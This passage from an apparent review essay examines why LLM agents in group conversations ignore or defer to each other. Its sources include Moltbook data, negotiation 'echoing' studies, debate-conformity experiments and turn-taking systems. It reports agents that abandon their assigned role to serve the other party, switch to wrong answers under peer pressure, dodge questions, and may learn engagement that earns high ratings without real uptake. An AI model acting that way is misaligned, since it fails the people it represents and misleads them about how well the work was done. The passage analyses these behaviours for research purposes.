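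So agents seem to have followed one line of the checklist and ignored another, which a simple instruction account doesn't easily explain. But the data cover only four days after the change, and the researchers split them at 5 March, when the archive first captured the new version. If the checklist changed on 1 March, some of the "before" days came after the change. Posting had also more than doubled only days earlier, so the fall might have had other causes.

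Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute behaviour that shifted after a change, such as posting volume and spam, to instructions. They attribute behaviour that persisted through all six changes, including flattering tone, uniform vocabulary and agents' absence from threads they had started, to the models. The second inference is shaky because most of the changes had nothing to do with those habits. Some of the tone may even come from the instructions, which encourage each agent to "be the friend who shows up". The researchers also blame the agents' absence on their instructions, because the checklist had no step for replies before March.

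### Customers who talk like hotel clerks

The opposite failure appears when two agents negotiate. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) paired a customer agent with a seller agent to book a hotel room, buy a car or order industrial supplies. Each agent had its own private instructions, tools and scoring rule, and saw only the other's messages. The researchers tested 22 customer models or settings against three sellers in more than 2,500 conversations, and GPT-4o judged whether either agent had abandoned its role.

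In one conversation, the hotel agent confirmed a reservation for a Mr. Smith. The customer agent, which had just made that booking, repeated the confirmation and added, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!" The rate of this kind of echoing varied with the model and the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64–73% of conversations across all three settings, while GPT-5 did so in 2–10%. Reasoning models echoed only slightly less than the others, averaging 32.8% compared with 37.7%, and more reasoning effort made no difference.

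These rates depend on the judge. People agreed with GPT-4o on 91.1% of the 150 conversations they reviewed, but on another sample GPT-4.1 found echoing in 46.2% of conversations and GPT-4o in 28.0%. The study covers only completed deals, which were 93% of the total, so a normal success rate would have hidden the problem.

Changing only the description of the agent's identity had a modest effect. The strictest version told customer agents that they represented only the customer's interests and weren't responsible for the hotel's success. Gemini 2.5 Flash still stayed above 60%, so the system prompt doesn't dominate in models like this one.

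Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, and the conversations where it occurred lasted 9.6 turns on average. The system prompt may lose influence as the transcript grows. Echoing may also start late because that is when the parties confirm the deal and a customer has the most clerk-like phrases to copy. Comparing long and short negotiations at the same stage would help separate the two explanations.

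Echoing is also probably not deference to the latest message. In one supply-chain conversation, the seller said that it lacked details of a certain battery in its catalogue. The customer agent, running on OpenAI's o3, took over the job of serving the other party and replied with a formal sales proposal, including a price and a delivery date. An agent that simply deferred to its partner would have accepted the answer or asked for an alternative.

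Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training is the cause, because models mostly learn to play assistants and service staff. Some reasoning traces fit this. One customer agent, about to close the conversation with the hotel, reasoned that "the user" wouldn't care about its score. The user label may encourage this confusion, but it can't be the whole explanation, because customers echoed more than sellers in all three settings, although each side presumably received the other's messages under the same label. Slipping into the role of an assistant is more noticeable in a customer, because a seller already sounds like one.

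The most successful remedy was to make each agent state its role in a separate field before writing its message. Echoing then fell to 9% in GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The size of the improvement is unclear, because this test left out the Gemini models, which had some of the highest rates, and included some models whose rates were already low. Adding a note to agents' earlier messages to remind them of their identity failed, and some agents copied the note into the conversation while continuing to talk like the hotel.

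### Agents that respond without instructions to do so

In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026), agents assigned each other tasks and agreed with each other by name, although the system prompt contained only an identifier and a list of peers. They would have had little reason to do this if agents mainly performed their instructions. One agent agreed with Agent-A about prioritising features because of a tight budget, then proposed a simple user interface, which built at least somewhat on Agent-A's point. The list of names may have led the agents to address each other, but the system prompt contained no instruction to do so.

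Agents also stray from their apparent roles. On Moltbook, 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their bio. However, a bio is a public description and may not be among an agent's instructions, which weakens this evidence.

Structured debates test this view better because their prompts do assign roles. In Pitre and colleagues' role-based debates, the system prompt for later rounds told each agent to stay within its assigned role. If this made agents neglect their peers' evidence, these debates should have failed more often, but there was no detectable difference. The benefit of having, say, a dedicated verifier may have offset any harm from performing a role.

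Pitre and colleagues applied the label "sycophancy" to only one of 3,211 failed debates, but their labelling method weakens this as evidence against the view. They had a language model assign each problem to one broad category and then to one specific label within it. Sycophancy came under communication, so a problem that the model had put under consensus could not be labelled sycophancy. Consensus had a very similar label, "social convergence without verification", for agents that agree because others agree, and it applied to 1,053 debates.

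*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) found a different result using a measure designed to score agents' tendency toward sycophantic agreement. It also tracked how often agents gave up correct answers during a disagreement, and linked this behaviour to the collapse of disagreement in debates. Pitre and colleagues also defined sycophancy only as deference to another agent, a user or a majority. A sceptic who keeps raising doubts that others have already answered would not meet that definition, so their count is not evidence for or against sycophancy toward a prompt.

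## The view that nothing rewards or requires a reply

An agent could read its peers well, be free under its instructions to answer them, and still have no reason to do so. When Ben asks Ada whether the lost customers include those who use the car park, Ada loses nothing by ignoring the question, because the program gives the next agent its turn anyway.

This view combines the claims that agents gain nothing by engaging with each other and that no rule requires them to reply. If the problem is the lack of incentive, agents should use each other's messages more once they have a stake in how the conversation turns out. If the problem is the lack of a rule, making an agent responsible for answering each question should help even when no agent has anything to gain.

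### When a reply helps the group but costs its writer

The incentive claim is a version of the free-rider problem, in which one member pays for something that benefits everyone. Suppose a reply costs its writer 2 and brings the group 12, shared equally:

writer's net gain = 12 ÷ number of members − 2

With five members, the writer's share is 2.4, so replying leaves the writer 0.4 ahead. With six, the writer breaks even. With ten, the share is 1.2 and the writer loses 0.8, although the group as a whole would still gain 10. If all ten members wrote one such reply, each would end up 10 ahead (10 × 1.2 − 2), but any one of them could do 0.8 better by staying silent while the other nine wrote. So members of larger groups should reply less, even if they all understand every message.

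An LLM agent fits the free-rider model only if its behaviour depends on gaining something from the group's success and losing something by writing. In most research debates, neither condition holds. The researchers pay for the tokens, the agents earn nothing, and the debate doesn't change the LLM itself. Pitre and colleagues found more empty contributions in teams of seven than in smaller ones, as the free-rider model predicts, but their agents had no stake that could have made them free riders.

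The conditions are easier to meet in training, because training changes a model to raise a score. If helping a peer never raises the score, training does not reinforce it. In deployment the model normally stays fixed, so stakes matter only if they appear in the agent's context, for example as a limit on messages, or lead the owner to change the agent's set-up. On Moltbook, the owner probably fits the free-rider model better than the agent does. The owner pays for the tokens and may want attention, and a reply deep in somebody else's thread is unlikely to attract much.

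### What training rewards

Chat models learn largely from rewards for single replies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method, makes a model more likely to write the kinds of answers people prefer. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) argues that this gives a model little reason to ask a clarifying question, because the benefit appears only in later turns. The same would apply in a group. If the reward covers only the reply itself, helping a peer reason better two turns later earns no reward.

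To change this, the researchers rewarded Llama-3.1-8B for what its replies led to. For each reply, GPT-4o-mini played the user and continued the conversation for a few turns, and the program scored the result:

conversation score = task success − length penalty + engagement rating from a language model

reward for a reply = average score of the simulated conversations that continue from it

The gains in task success were fairly small. One trained version solved 13.0% of coding problems and 16.5% of maths problems, compared with 11.0% and 12.5% for a version that had only been prompted to ask questions. In a separate test, 201 people wrote documents with an AI assistant. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time.

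The most useful comparison for the incentive claim comes from the document task, where rewards that included a reply's later effects worked better than a reward with the same components that scored only the immediate reply. So rewarding later effects helped the model beyond any benefit from rewarding engagement. But the model's partner was a single user whose wishes it had to discover, rather than a peer whose argument it had to answer.

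Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, come closer to a group conversation by training agents together in debates. A separate model, the verifier, estimates the probability that each answer is correct. An agent's reward includes this score for its own answer and the average score of all agents in later rounds. With two rounds weighted equally, the formula is:

reward = (own score now + average score of all agents in the next round) ÷ 2

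Suppose three agents all score 0.5 now and would score 0.5 again. If one agent's message raises everyone's next score to 0.8, that agent's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.65, so it gains by helping others. When a message helps only one peer, though, the gain is smaller in larger groups. Raising one peer's score by 0.3 adds 0.05 to the writer's reward in a group of three, but only 0.015 in a group of ten.

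The researchers trained Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on one kind of task and tested groups of three on another. The tasks were school maths and inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another). Training affected only the second and third rounds, so the first-round scores are identical.

| Test | Agents | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Untrained | 67.7% | 68.8% | 64.0% |
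| Maths | Trained on inference | 67.7% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| Inference | Untrained | 48.2% | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Inference | Trained on maths | 48.2% | 49.9% | 50.7% |

The untrained agents got worse in the third round, while the trained ones kept improving. The trained models were no better at answering questions without a discussion, so they had not simply learned more maths. But from the second round on, each agent also saw its own earlier answer. There was no control in which agents saw only their own earlier answers, so training may have mostly taught them to recheck their own work.

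Park and colleagues also tried giving agents extra rewards for good changes of answer. A reward for following a correct majority improved the balance of good over bad changes by 9.5%. They also report a 2.57% gain from rewarding agents for leaving a wrong majority, but the published rates don't support it. Subtracting the rate of bad changes from the rate of good ones gives 0.0681 without that reward and 0.0678 with it. On this evidence, rewards can teach agents to follow a correct majority, which they can do without engaging with anyone's reasons.

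Training by imitation worked worse than training by reward. When the researchers trained a model on 1,280 of the best debates that untrained agents had produced, its accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points in both later rounds. That may have been too few examples for the model to learn to debate well.

Another approach is to train agents on conversations in which they must resolve a disagreement and convince a partner. According to *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that models should learn from conversation, Collaborative Reasoner (Ni and colleagues, 2025) used this approach and improved reasoning by up to 29% over a model working alone. That figure doesn't measure whether the agents' messages used what their partners had written.

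CollabLLM measures task success and a general impression of engagement, and MAPoRL measures revision. These results support the claim that rewards affect how much agents gain from a conversation, but none directly measures uptake, or what agents do with each other's messages.

### Whether a partner's help encourages or discourages replies

Park and colleagues use a simple game to argue that partners need to train together. On each turn, an agent can work alone or collaborate by contributing a partial idea. Collaborating earns less at first, but if the agents do it enough, they solve the problem and both earn more from then on.

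Suppose that working alone earns 0.6 per turn, collaborating earns 0.4, and a solved problem earns 1. There are two turns, and the agents solve the problem only if both collaborate on the first. If the partner does so with probability p, an agent can expect:

collaborate first: 0.4 + p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.6 = 1.0 + 0.4p

work alone: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2

An agent benefits from collaborating only if the probability p that its partner collaborates is at least 0.5, so an agent that trains with an unhelpful partner learns to work alone. In simulations of longer versions of the game, an agent with a fixed partner tended to avoid collaborating even when the partner collaborated 50–70% of the time. Two agents that adapted to each other collaborated much more. This evidence comes from the game, not from comparing language models trained separately with models trained together.

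Park and colleagues' published condition for collaborating matches this calculation, but they state it for problems that need only one collaborative action. If one were enough, the incentive would be reversed. Collaborating would earn 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, and working alone would earn 0.6 + p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.6 = 1.2 + 0.4p. Collaborating would then earn at least as much as working alone only if p were at most 0.5, because a helpful partner would probably do the work anyway.

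Solving a hidden profile takes facts from several agents, so each has more reason to contribute if the others do. When someone makes a mistaken claim, one good rebuttal is enough, so each agent can leave it to somebody else. Real conversations include both kinds of problem, and training on one may not produce the right habits for the other.

### What upvotes reward on Moltbook

The upvote is the closest thing to a reward that researchers have studied at scale in deployed agents. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,335 Moltbook agents from 27 January to 28 February. For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. This share was about 60% among the agents with the most karma (a running total of approval) and fell steadily as karma decreased, to about 35% among agents with a karma of around 5. The researchers conclude that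 agents respond strongly to social rewards.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. If upvotes had no effect, an agent's top post could be anywhere in its history. With n posts, the expected share after the top one would then be:

(n − 1) ÷ 2n

Chance would produce 33% for an agent with three posts and 45% for one with ten, and the figure always stays below 50%. So 35% is roughly what chance would produce for an agent that posted three or four times.

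The 60% among popular agents exceeds chance, but these agents may be popular because they kept posting. Agents that keep posting after a success have more opportunities to collect karma, so ranking agents by karma selects for them. Moltbook also changed in ways unrelated to an agent's upvotes. Its instructions raised the check-in rate on 5 February, and a flood of token posts followed four days later. Either change could easily have led an agent that had its best post in the first week to post more afterwards.

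Feng and colleagues also compared agents' posts with their public descriptions. After the top post, 71.0% of 9,214 agents wrote posts less similar to their descriptions, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. This comparison also lacks a control group. Agents active for at least a week drifted from their descriptions anyway, from 0.509 on the first day to a cumulative average of 0.476 by the seventh, on a measure that also includes comments. The many token posts would differ greatly from most descriptions, so they could account for much of the drift.

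It is also unclear how an upvote would change an agent's behaviour. The model doesn't learn from it automatically. The agent would have to read its score and have some instruction or habit that led it to respond, or the owner would have to notice the success and adjust the agent. The dataset doesn't contain enough information to distinguish these cases.

Even if upvotes do lead agents to post more, the extra posts are opening statements, which could make parallel monologue worse. The most relevant incentive would be a reward for good replies. Testing it would require randomly giving extra upvotes to some agents' replies and counting the posts and replies those agents wrote next.

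Feng and colleagues did find one sign of social pressure without any formal reward. They collected 886 posts about the token posts from communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, and 305 of them were complaints. One objected that there were "zero actual conversations". But the agents complained in new posts instead of replying to the agents responsible. Most hostile comments got no reply. That fits the incentive claim, since answering hostility brings little benefit, but it could also be because the models have learned to avoid conflict.

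### Debates that give nobody a particular reply to write

The standard debate protocol doesn't make anyone responsible for telling a particular agent what is wrong with its answer. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) identifies this as a reason debates fail. An agent with an almost correct answer, one with a calculation error and one with a false assumption need different feedback, but all may receive only the other agents' solutions. As the remedy, the paper proposes having agents engage with specific peers.

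*DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* (2025) partly requires agents to respond to each other. Each agent must say why its own answer might be wrong, then criticise the reasoning of exactly two peers by naming a specific flaw or a step it can't verify. It may change its answer only if it adds at least one new step of reasoning.

With three agents, this rule guarantees that everyone receives two criticisms. In a larger group, each agent receives two on average, but some may receive none unless the program assigns the pairs. The rule also doesn't require agents to answer the criticisms they receive.

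### Models that speak whenever a program calls them

*When2Speak* points out that chat models' training assumes a response is always warranted, and a model normally writes something each time a program calls it. But that message may not answer anyone. An agent that has nothing to add on its turn will usually write something anyway, which is one source of fluent filler.

To teach models when to stay silent, the researchers had GPT-4-turbo write 16,000 group conversations with two to six human speakers and an AI participant. The tested models saw up to eight recent messages and had to decide whether to speak. About 14% of the decisions called for speaking. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is calculated from the published error rates and that 14%.

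| Version | Missed when it should speak | Spoke when it should be silent | Share of its messages that were unwarranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 12.8% | 73.1% | 84% |
| Trained on examples | 52.1% | 4.4% | 37% |
| Then trained with rewards | 18.6% | 22.7% | 64% |

Training on examples made the model too quiet. Rewards then made it speak up again, but it also interrupted more. In a harder version of the task, where the model had to write its contribution instead of a symbol for "speak", the model trained on examples missed 76.8% of the turns where it should have spoken.

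The tendency to talk too much also varies between models. With the same prompt and no training, Qwen3-4B spoke in 89.7% of the cases that called for silence, while Qwen3-8B never spoke. The correct times to speak were those at which GPT-4-turbo had placed an AI message, so the scores partly reflect that model's timing.

The dataset builds on two earlier projects. *DiscussLLM* (Patel and colleagues, 2025) introduced a silent symbol that a model could use to pass on its turn. *Speak or Stay Silent* (Bhagtani and colleagues, 2026) took about 120,000 decision points from recorded meetings, the television series *Friends* and company earnings calls. Using real speech avoids letting one model define good timing, but nobody in those recordings was deciding whether an AI assistant should contribute.

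These studies mostly concern an assistant in a group of people, where staying silent is often polite. When agents talk to each other, the option to pass could reduce filler, but it could also leave more questions unanswered unless a rule requires agents to answer the questions they receive.

### Knowing who should reply

A duty to answer works only if the agent can tell which messages are meant for it. Fukuda and colleagues tested whether models could identify the addressee in recordings of four-person meetings. On the subset also judged by people, the human judges were right 66.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 61.4%. On the full set, Qwen3-14B scored 52.3%, compared with 47.6% for always guessing "the group".

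The models did better at predicting who would speak next, and Qwen3-14B beat the human judges at this task. The judges were not native English speakers and had no written record of earlier remarks, so the comparison may understate what people can do. Without the earlier conversation, Gemini's score for predicting the next speaker, which combines precision and recall, fell from 57.7 to 25.7, close to the 25 expected from random guessing.

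So a model can predict fairly well who usually talks next without being able to identify who is expected to reply. Part of the difficulty is specific to speech. When Fukuda and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B information about where the speaker was looking, its next-speaker score rose from 51.1 to 67.7. Agents that exchange text have no gaze to follow, but a program can attach an addressee to every message, which would remove most of the problem.

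An explicit addressee can't be the whole answer, because people often converse without naming one. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, used human group chats in which only about 5% of messages addressed a particular person. GPT-4o predicted the next speaker correctly 69.7% of the time after those messages, but only 12.1% of the time, about the same as random guessing, after messages open to anyone. If people in these chats still responded to each other most of the time, as seems likely, something other than a direct obligation led them to respond.

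### Letting agents choose when to speak

Liu, Wu and colleagues suggest that people join a conversation when they have a thought they want to express. Their system imitates this by having each agent write private thoughts during the conversation and rate its motivation to share each one. When anyone may speak, an agent normally does so only if one of its thoughts scores above a threshold, but it always replies to a message addressed to it.

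The researchers simulated 100 casual conversations, each with four agents and 15 turns. Half used this system. In the other half, a model predicted the next speaker, who then wrote a message based on a fixed persona. Ten people rated the conversations. They preferred the new system in 82% of comparisons and rated its conversations significantly more coherent. The published test statistic implies that a random conversation from the new system would be rated more coherent than a random one from the old system about 75% of the time, counting ties as half.

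The raters' comments on the old system describe something close to parallel monologue. One rater complained that nobody responded when somebody mentioned walking a dog on the beach. But the new system changed both what agents wrote and when they wrote it, and required them to reply when addressed, so the study doesn't show which change made the difference.

Two experiments with games help to separate them. Nonomura and Mori (2025), in *Who speaks next?*, had four agents discuss a murder, with each agent playing a character who had secrets and goals. They compared three turn schedules, with 50 conversations of ten turns for each:

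- In the equal-turns version, every agent spoke once per round in random order.
- In the free-choice version, agents rated the importance of what they wanted to say, and the highest rating won the turn.
- The duty version worked like free choice, except that when an agent asked someone a question or made a similar demand, that agent had to speak next and the prompt labelled its turn as a response.

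The duty to answer reduced breakdowns in conversation. A language model judged how many messages in each conversation caused a breakdown, for example by ignoring a question or suddenly changing the subject. Most conversations with the duty had about one such message, while those with equal turns or free choice had between one and eight, and the difference was significant in both comparisons. Coherence ratings were significantly higher with the duty than with free choice, but not significantly higher than with equal turns (p = 0.084). Human raters, who gave points for sharing information and reasoning about the case, scored the duty version at 7.45 on average, equal turns at 5.89 and free choice at 4.61. Only the gap between duty and free choice was significant.

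Free choice did badly because the agents chose to speak too often. In one example, an agent playing a character called Kozue took five turns in a row and asked a question in each, so nobody could answer. The agents' goals gave them a strong incentive to talk but not to leave room for replies. This is a problem for any simple version of the incentive claim.

The duty version made two changes at once. It gave the addressee the next turn and told it to respond. The equal-turns result suggests that many questions get answered as long as the addressee eventually gets a turn, though the answers may come late. Part of the drop in ignored questions is also to be expected from a program that detects questions and labels the next turn as a response. Still, the same models answered many more questions under this rule, so lack of ability can't explain most of the earlier failures.

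Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What to Say*, adapted the private-thoughts system to Werewolf, a game in which players try to find a hidden enemy through discussion. They compared two versions in which agents had to reply when addressed. Otherwise, agents in one version used private thoughts to decide when to speak, while those in the other spoke at random 30% of the time when the floor was open. Ten people each watched six of the 60 games and rated coherence at 4.5 out of 7 with private thoughts and 4.2 without. None of the differences on six scales was significant. Four people preferred the simpler version, three preferred private thoughts, and three had no preference.

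With only ten raters, the study could have missed a moderate effect. But it raises the possibility that much of the earlier improvement came from the requirement to reply, which both Werewolf versions had, rather than from the private thoughts.

The Werewolf agents also show that a duty to reply doesn't guarantee replies. The most common complaint about the private-thoughts version was that players didn't answer questions put to them. Tanaka and colleagues suspect delay, because this version called the model five times before each message, compared with twice in the simpler version. The limit on messages may also have contributed. The competition for which they built the system allows four messages a day, and the program reserves the last for announcing a vote. Each answer therefore uses up one of the other three, a tradeoff that LLM agents rarely face.

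These experiments support the obligation claim somewhat better than the incentive claim. An enforced duty to reply reduced ignored questions, while letting agents speak when motivated helped in one study, made things worse in another and had no detectable effect in the third. But the program has to enforce the duty. Moltbook's March checklist included an instruction to reply to activity on one's own posts, but authors took part in their own threads no more often than before.

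### Rewards and rules can produce the appearance of engagement

The main objection to both claims is that agents may learn to look responsive without using what others wrote. CollabLLM shows how this could happen. On the document task, the trained model's engagement was rated 92 out of 100, compared with 62 for the version that was only prompted to ask questions, but its finished documents were only slightly more similar to the target text (36.8 versus 35.0). A similar rating was part of the reward, so training may have taught the model to write what gets high ratings. Users in a separate test were satisfied, which suggests that the engagement was not entirely superficial, but this doesn't explain why the rating improved so much more than the documents.

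Rules are open to the same objection. An agent that must criticise two peers has to produce two criticisms even when both peers are right. *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* itself notes that phrases like "identify any errors" reliably make models write words like "mistake". Letting an agent name a step it can't verify gives it an honest alternative to inventing an error, but a count of criticisms wouldn't show whether the agent used it.

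In the murder mystery, agents still ignored about 40 questions across the 50 conversations with the duty to answer, and some of these cases looked strategic. One agent played a character who had to keep quiet about a lipstick. When another character brought up the lipstick, the agent replied "Maybe so" and started talking about a ring. This met the obligation in form but avoided the subject. A duty to answer can get an agent to reply, but what the agent says still depends on its goals.

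Researchers could detect the difference by changing a fact in a peer's message and checking whether the next message changes with it. Suppose Cleo tells Dev in one run that the car park is half empty on Saturdays, and in a second run that it is full. If Dev thanks Cleo for an excellent point about parking and makes the same proposal both times, Dev has addressed Cleo without taking up what Cleo said.

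A related problem is that an agent may accept a suggestion merely because it comes from a helper. A prompt in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (2025) could help with this. In that study, agents discuss the weights of some blocks while another agent makes suggestions. The prompt includes a warning that a suggestion "will definitely not improve your performance", but also an instruction to adjust their reasoning if the suggestion is valid. Comparing replies written with and without the warning would show how much the agents' agreement depends on expecting suggestions to help.

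An experiment could test the two claims separately. Researchers would train some agents on the correctness of their own answers and others on the team's final result. In half of each group's debates, a program would enforce a duty to answer questions. If the incentive claim is right, agents trained on the team's result should use changed facts more often even without the duty. If the obligation claim is right, the duty should have this effect even on agents trained only on their own answers. If agents merely name each other more often, the reward or the duty would have produced only the appearance of engagement.

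Free riding needs a further test because larger groups also produce longer transcripts. Researchers could keep the group at five agents, penalize each agent for every message during training, and vary only the share of the team's score that each agent receives. In the example with a penalty of 2 and a benefit of 12, cutting the writer's share from a fifth to a tenth should stop the replies.

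## Whether agents ignore their peers or give way too easily

The three explanations predict different effects on an agent's answer when its peers disagree. If the agent loses track of what others wrote, their messages can't change its answer. If it is performing a role, it should change its answer only when the role calls for it. If the problem is that nothing requires a reply, the answer may or may not change, because an agent can adopt a peer's answer without replying to anyone.

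Qian found that positions hardly moved in debate, while several other studies found that agents switched to their peers' answers almost at once. These findings seem to conflict, and at most one can be the general rule. The switching is conformity rather than echoing, because the agents keep their roles.

### Changes that peers did not cause

A changed answer is poor evidence of peer influence unless researchers know how often agents change their answers without seeing their peers' responses. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured this with five copies of GPT-4o on 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. The copies disagreed on about a fifth of the questions. On 1,040 of these, each agent made three separate second attempts, starting from its first answer each time. It saw nothing from its peers in one attempt (the reflection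 control), their answers in another, and their answers and reasoning in the third.

In the control, where agents saw no peers, 37.0% of the 5,200 first answers changed. Among the 3,277 agents that kept their answer in the control, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer when they saw only their peers' answers. Another 487 switched only when they also saw the peers' reasoning.

| What preceded the change | Changes | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
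|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering again alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Seeing peers' reasoning too | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Answering again alone had the best balance of corrections over new errors, partly because peers often didn't have the right answer either. Of the agents that were wrong and stayed wrong in the control, 49.2% had no peer with the right answer. Hao and colleagues therefore looked only at wrong agents that had a correct peer, and adjusted for how many peers shared each agent's first answer. On this comparison, GPT-4o was somewhat more likely to adopt right answers than wrong ones, with 33.1% of wrong agents switching to the right answer and 24.4% of right agents switching to a wrong one.

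The 29.3% probably overestimates peer influence slightly. An agent that kept its answer in one control run might have changed it in another, so some of the changes attributed to peers may have been noise.

The amount of noise also varies between models. On MMLU-Pro questions where copies of the same model disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers without seeing its peers' answers, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. When Qwen3-Plus did see its peers' answers, it changed only 47.8%. Without the no-peer control, that figure would look like heavy conformity, even though seeing peers' answers made the model change its own less often.

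Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, had no such control for changed answers. They ran two-round debates among three agents, in ten combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On commonsense questions, all ten groups did worse after debating than if they had voted on their first answers. On school maths, six of the ten did better. Across the debates, more agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse.

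That last comparison depends heavily on how many agents start out right. Suppose 75 of 100 agents have the right answer. If 10% of those switch to a wrong answer and 20% of the other 25 switch to the right one, the group loses 7.5 right answers and gains 5. The group ends up less accurate even though agents with wrong answers are twice as likely to switch. Debate did harm the groups whose accuracy fell, but a count of changes doesn't show that agents prefer wrong answers.

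Wynn and colleagues also told agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. This didn't make the agents less likely to abandon right answers, and often made them more likely to. This result is weak evidence against the incentive claim, because telling agents about payoffs is very different from training them on rewards, and the prompts with and without the payoff both asked each agent for an "updated answer".

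### What an agent has decided before it writes

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, studied when an agent makes up its mind. They assembled 2,400 questions, a third on knowledge and reasoning, a third on values, and a third on safety and refusal. Of these, 1,700 have a reference answer. The other 700, such as whether legislators should face strict term limits, have none, so they show only whether an agent changes its position. Three copies of one model answered alone and then debated for three rounds, each reading the others' previous messages. The reflection control ran for the same number of rounds, but each agent saw only its own earlier response.

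To find out what an agent would have answered before reasoning, the researchers made it give its final answer immediately after reading the messages and recorded the most probable option. They did this for the turns in which the agent went on to change its answer, and left out questions with numerical answers.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes already fixed before writing, in debate | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
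| Changes already fixed before writing, in reflection | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |
| Accuracy of debate compared with a vote on first answers | +1.2 points | +0.5 points (not significant) | +1.2 points |
| Unanimous wrong answers, debate compared with reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |

In about half to two thirds of the cases where an agent changed its answer during debate, it was already leaning towards the new answer before it wrote any of its own reasoning. Batra and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning often elaborates a decision the agent has already made.

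Any influence from peers would produce some gap between debate and reflection, even if the agents considered every argument carefully. In reflection, the only answer in the context is usually the agent's own earlier one, so a new answer has to come from new reasoning or from chance, whereas in debate the agent can often read the new answer in a peer's message.

One of the checks is also harder to interpret than the researchers suggest. Before forcing Qwen to answer, they inserted reasoning it had written about a different question. The gap between debate and reflection shrank from 43.0 points to 4.6, while neutral filler of the same length left it intact. They conclude that arbitrary reasoning doesn't preserve the effect. But most of the shrinkage came from agents that had no peers, since the reflection figure rose to 48.0% while the debate figure fell only to 52.6%. The irrelevant reasoning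 may simply have made those agents more likely to abandon their old answers.

### A peer's answer, its reasoning and its label

To see what makes a message persuasive, Batra and colleagues showed agents either only a peer's final answer or only its reasoning, with the line stating the answer removed. They measured the effect in logits:

margin = ln(probability of the peer's answer) − ln(probability of the agent's own answer)

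On Qwen, the answer alone raised this margin by 0.59, the reasoning alone by 1.31, and the full message by 1.95. If an agent choosing between two options gave the peer's option a 20% probability, seeing only the answer would raise that to about 31%, only the reasoning to 48%, and both to 64%. The reasoning accounted for 69% of the sum of the two separate effects on Qwen and 60% on Gemma.

This probably overstates how persuasive the reasons themselves are. "Reasoning alone" is also longer, and it still conveys the answer, because an argument usually makes clear which option it supports even without its last line.

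The label on a message also mattered a good deal. When the researchers swapped the labels on a peer's response and the agent's own previous response, agents favoured whichever text was labelled as theirs. The label's effect was 0.75 logits on Qwen, 1.09 on Llama and 1.30 on Gemma. Moving the text to another place in the prompt had almost no effect. So a peer's message has to overcome an agent's bias towards text labelled as its own, whether or not the agent wrote it.

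Agents also gave some weight to a peer's reliability. Describing a peer as having a strong rather than a poor track record raised its influence by 0.56 to 1.91 logits, depending on the model. Calling the peer a professor rather than an ordinary member of the public raised it by 0.01 to 0.79 logits. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description.

The same argument has a different effect depending on who seems to have made it, so these results don't fit an agent that gives way to anybody. They also don't fit one that ignores its peers.

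### When three agents count as one

Agreement between agents is useful evidence only if they could have disagreed. A standard formula from statistics gives the number of independent opinions that a group is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of agents and r is the correlation between their errors. Three agents count as three if they err independently (r = 0) and as one if they always fail together (r = 1). With r at 0.9, they count as 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.9), or about 1.07.

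Batra and colleagues use this formula with n set to 3. Their r is the correlation between agents' correctness on the same question, so two agents that choose different wrong answers still count as failing together. After three rounds of debate, the effective number was 1.07 for all three models, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9. After three rounds of reflection, the effective number was between 1.27 and 1.62.

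The reflection figures are well below three because copies of one model tend to find the same questions hard, whether or not they talk. The researchers therefore separately analyzed the questions on which the agents initially disagreed. After twelve rounds on these questions, debating agents counted as 1.02 to 1.07, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in reflection.

A debate can go well and still produce a low number. If one agent had the right answer whenever it was available and always convinced the other two, the group's number would also end up close to one. But when the number is low, three matching answers after a debate don't count as three separate confirmations.

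Llama agents were unanimously wrong on 19.2% of questions in debate, compared with 11.8% in reflection, although debate was slightly more accurate than the initial vote. A team split two to one in favor of a wrong answer gives the same result as a unanimous team, but the split lets a reader see that the answer is in doubt. Debate tended to remove that sign of doubt. When a group started out split two to one and ended unanimous, it settled on the initial majority's answer in 73–83% of cases.

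### The argument that debate adds nothing to a vote

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect so little from debate. In its model, each agent puts some weight on every possible answer. The agent's belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight, which is also the probability that the agent gives that answer. In each round, the agent sees every agent's answer, including its own, and adds one unit of weight to an answer for each agent that gave it.

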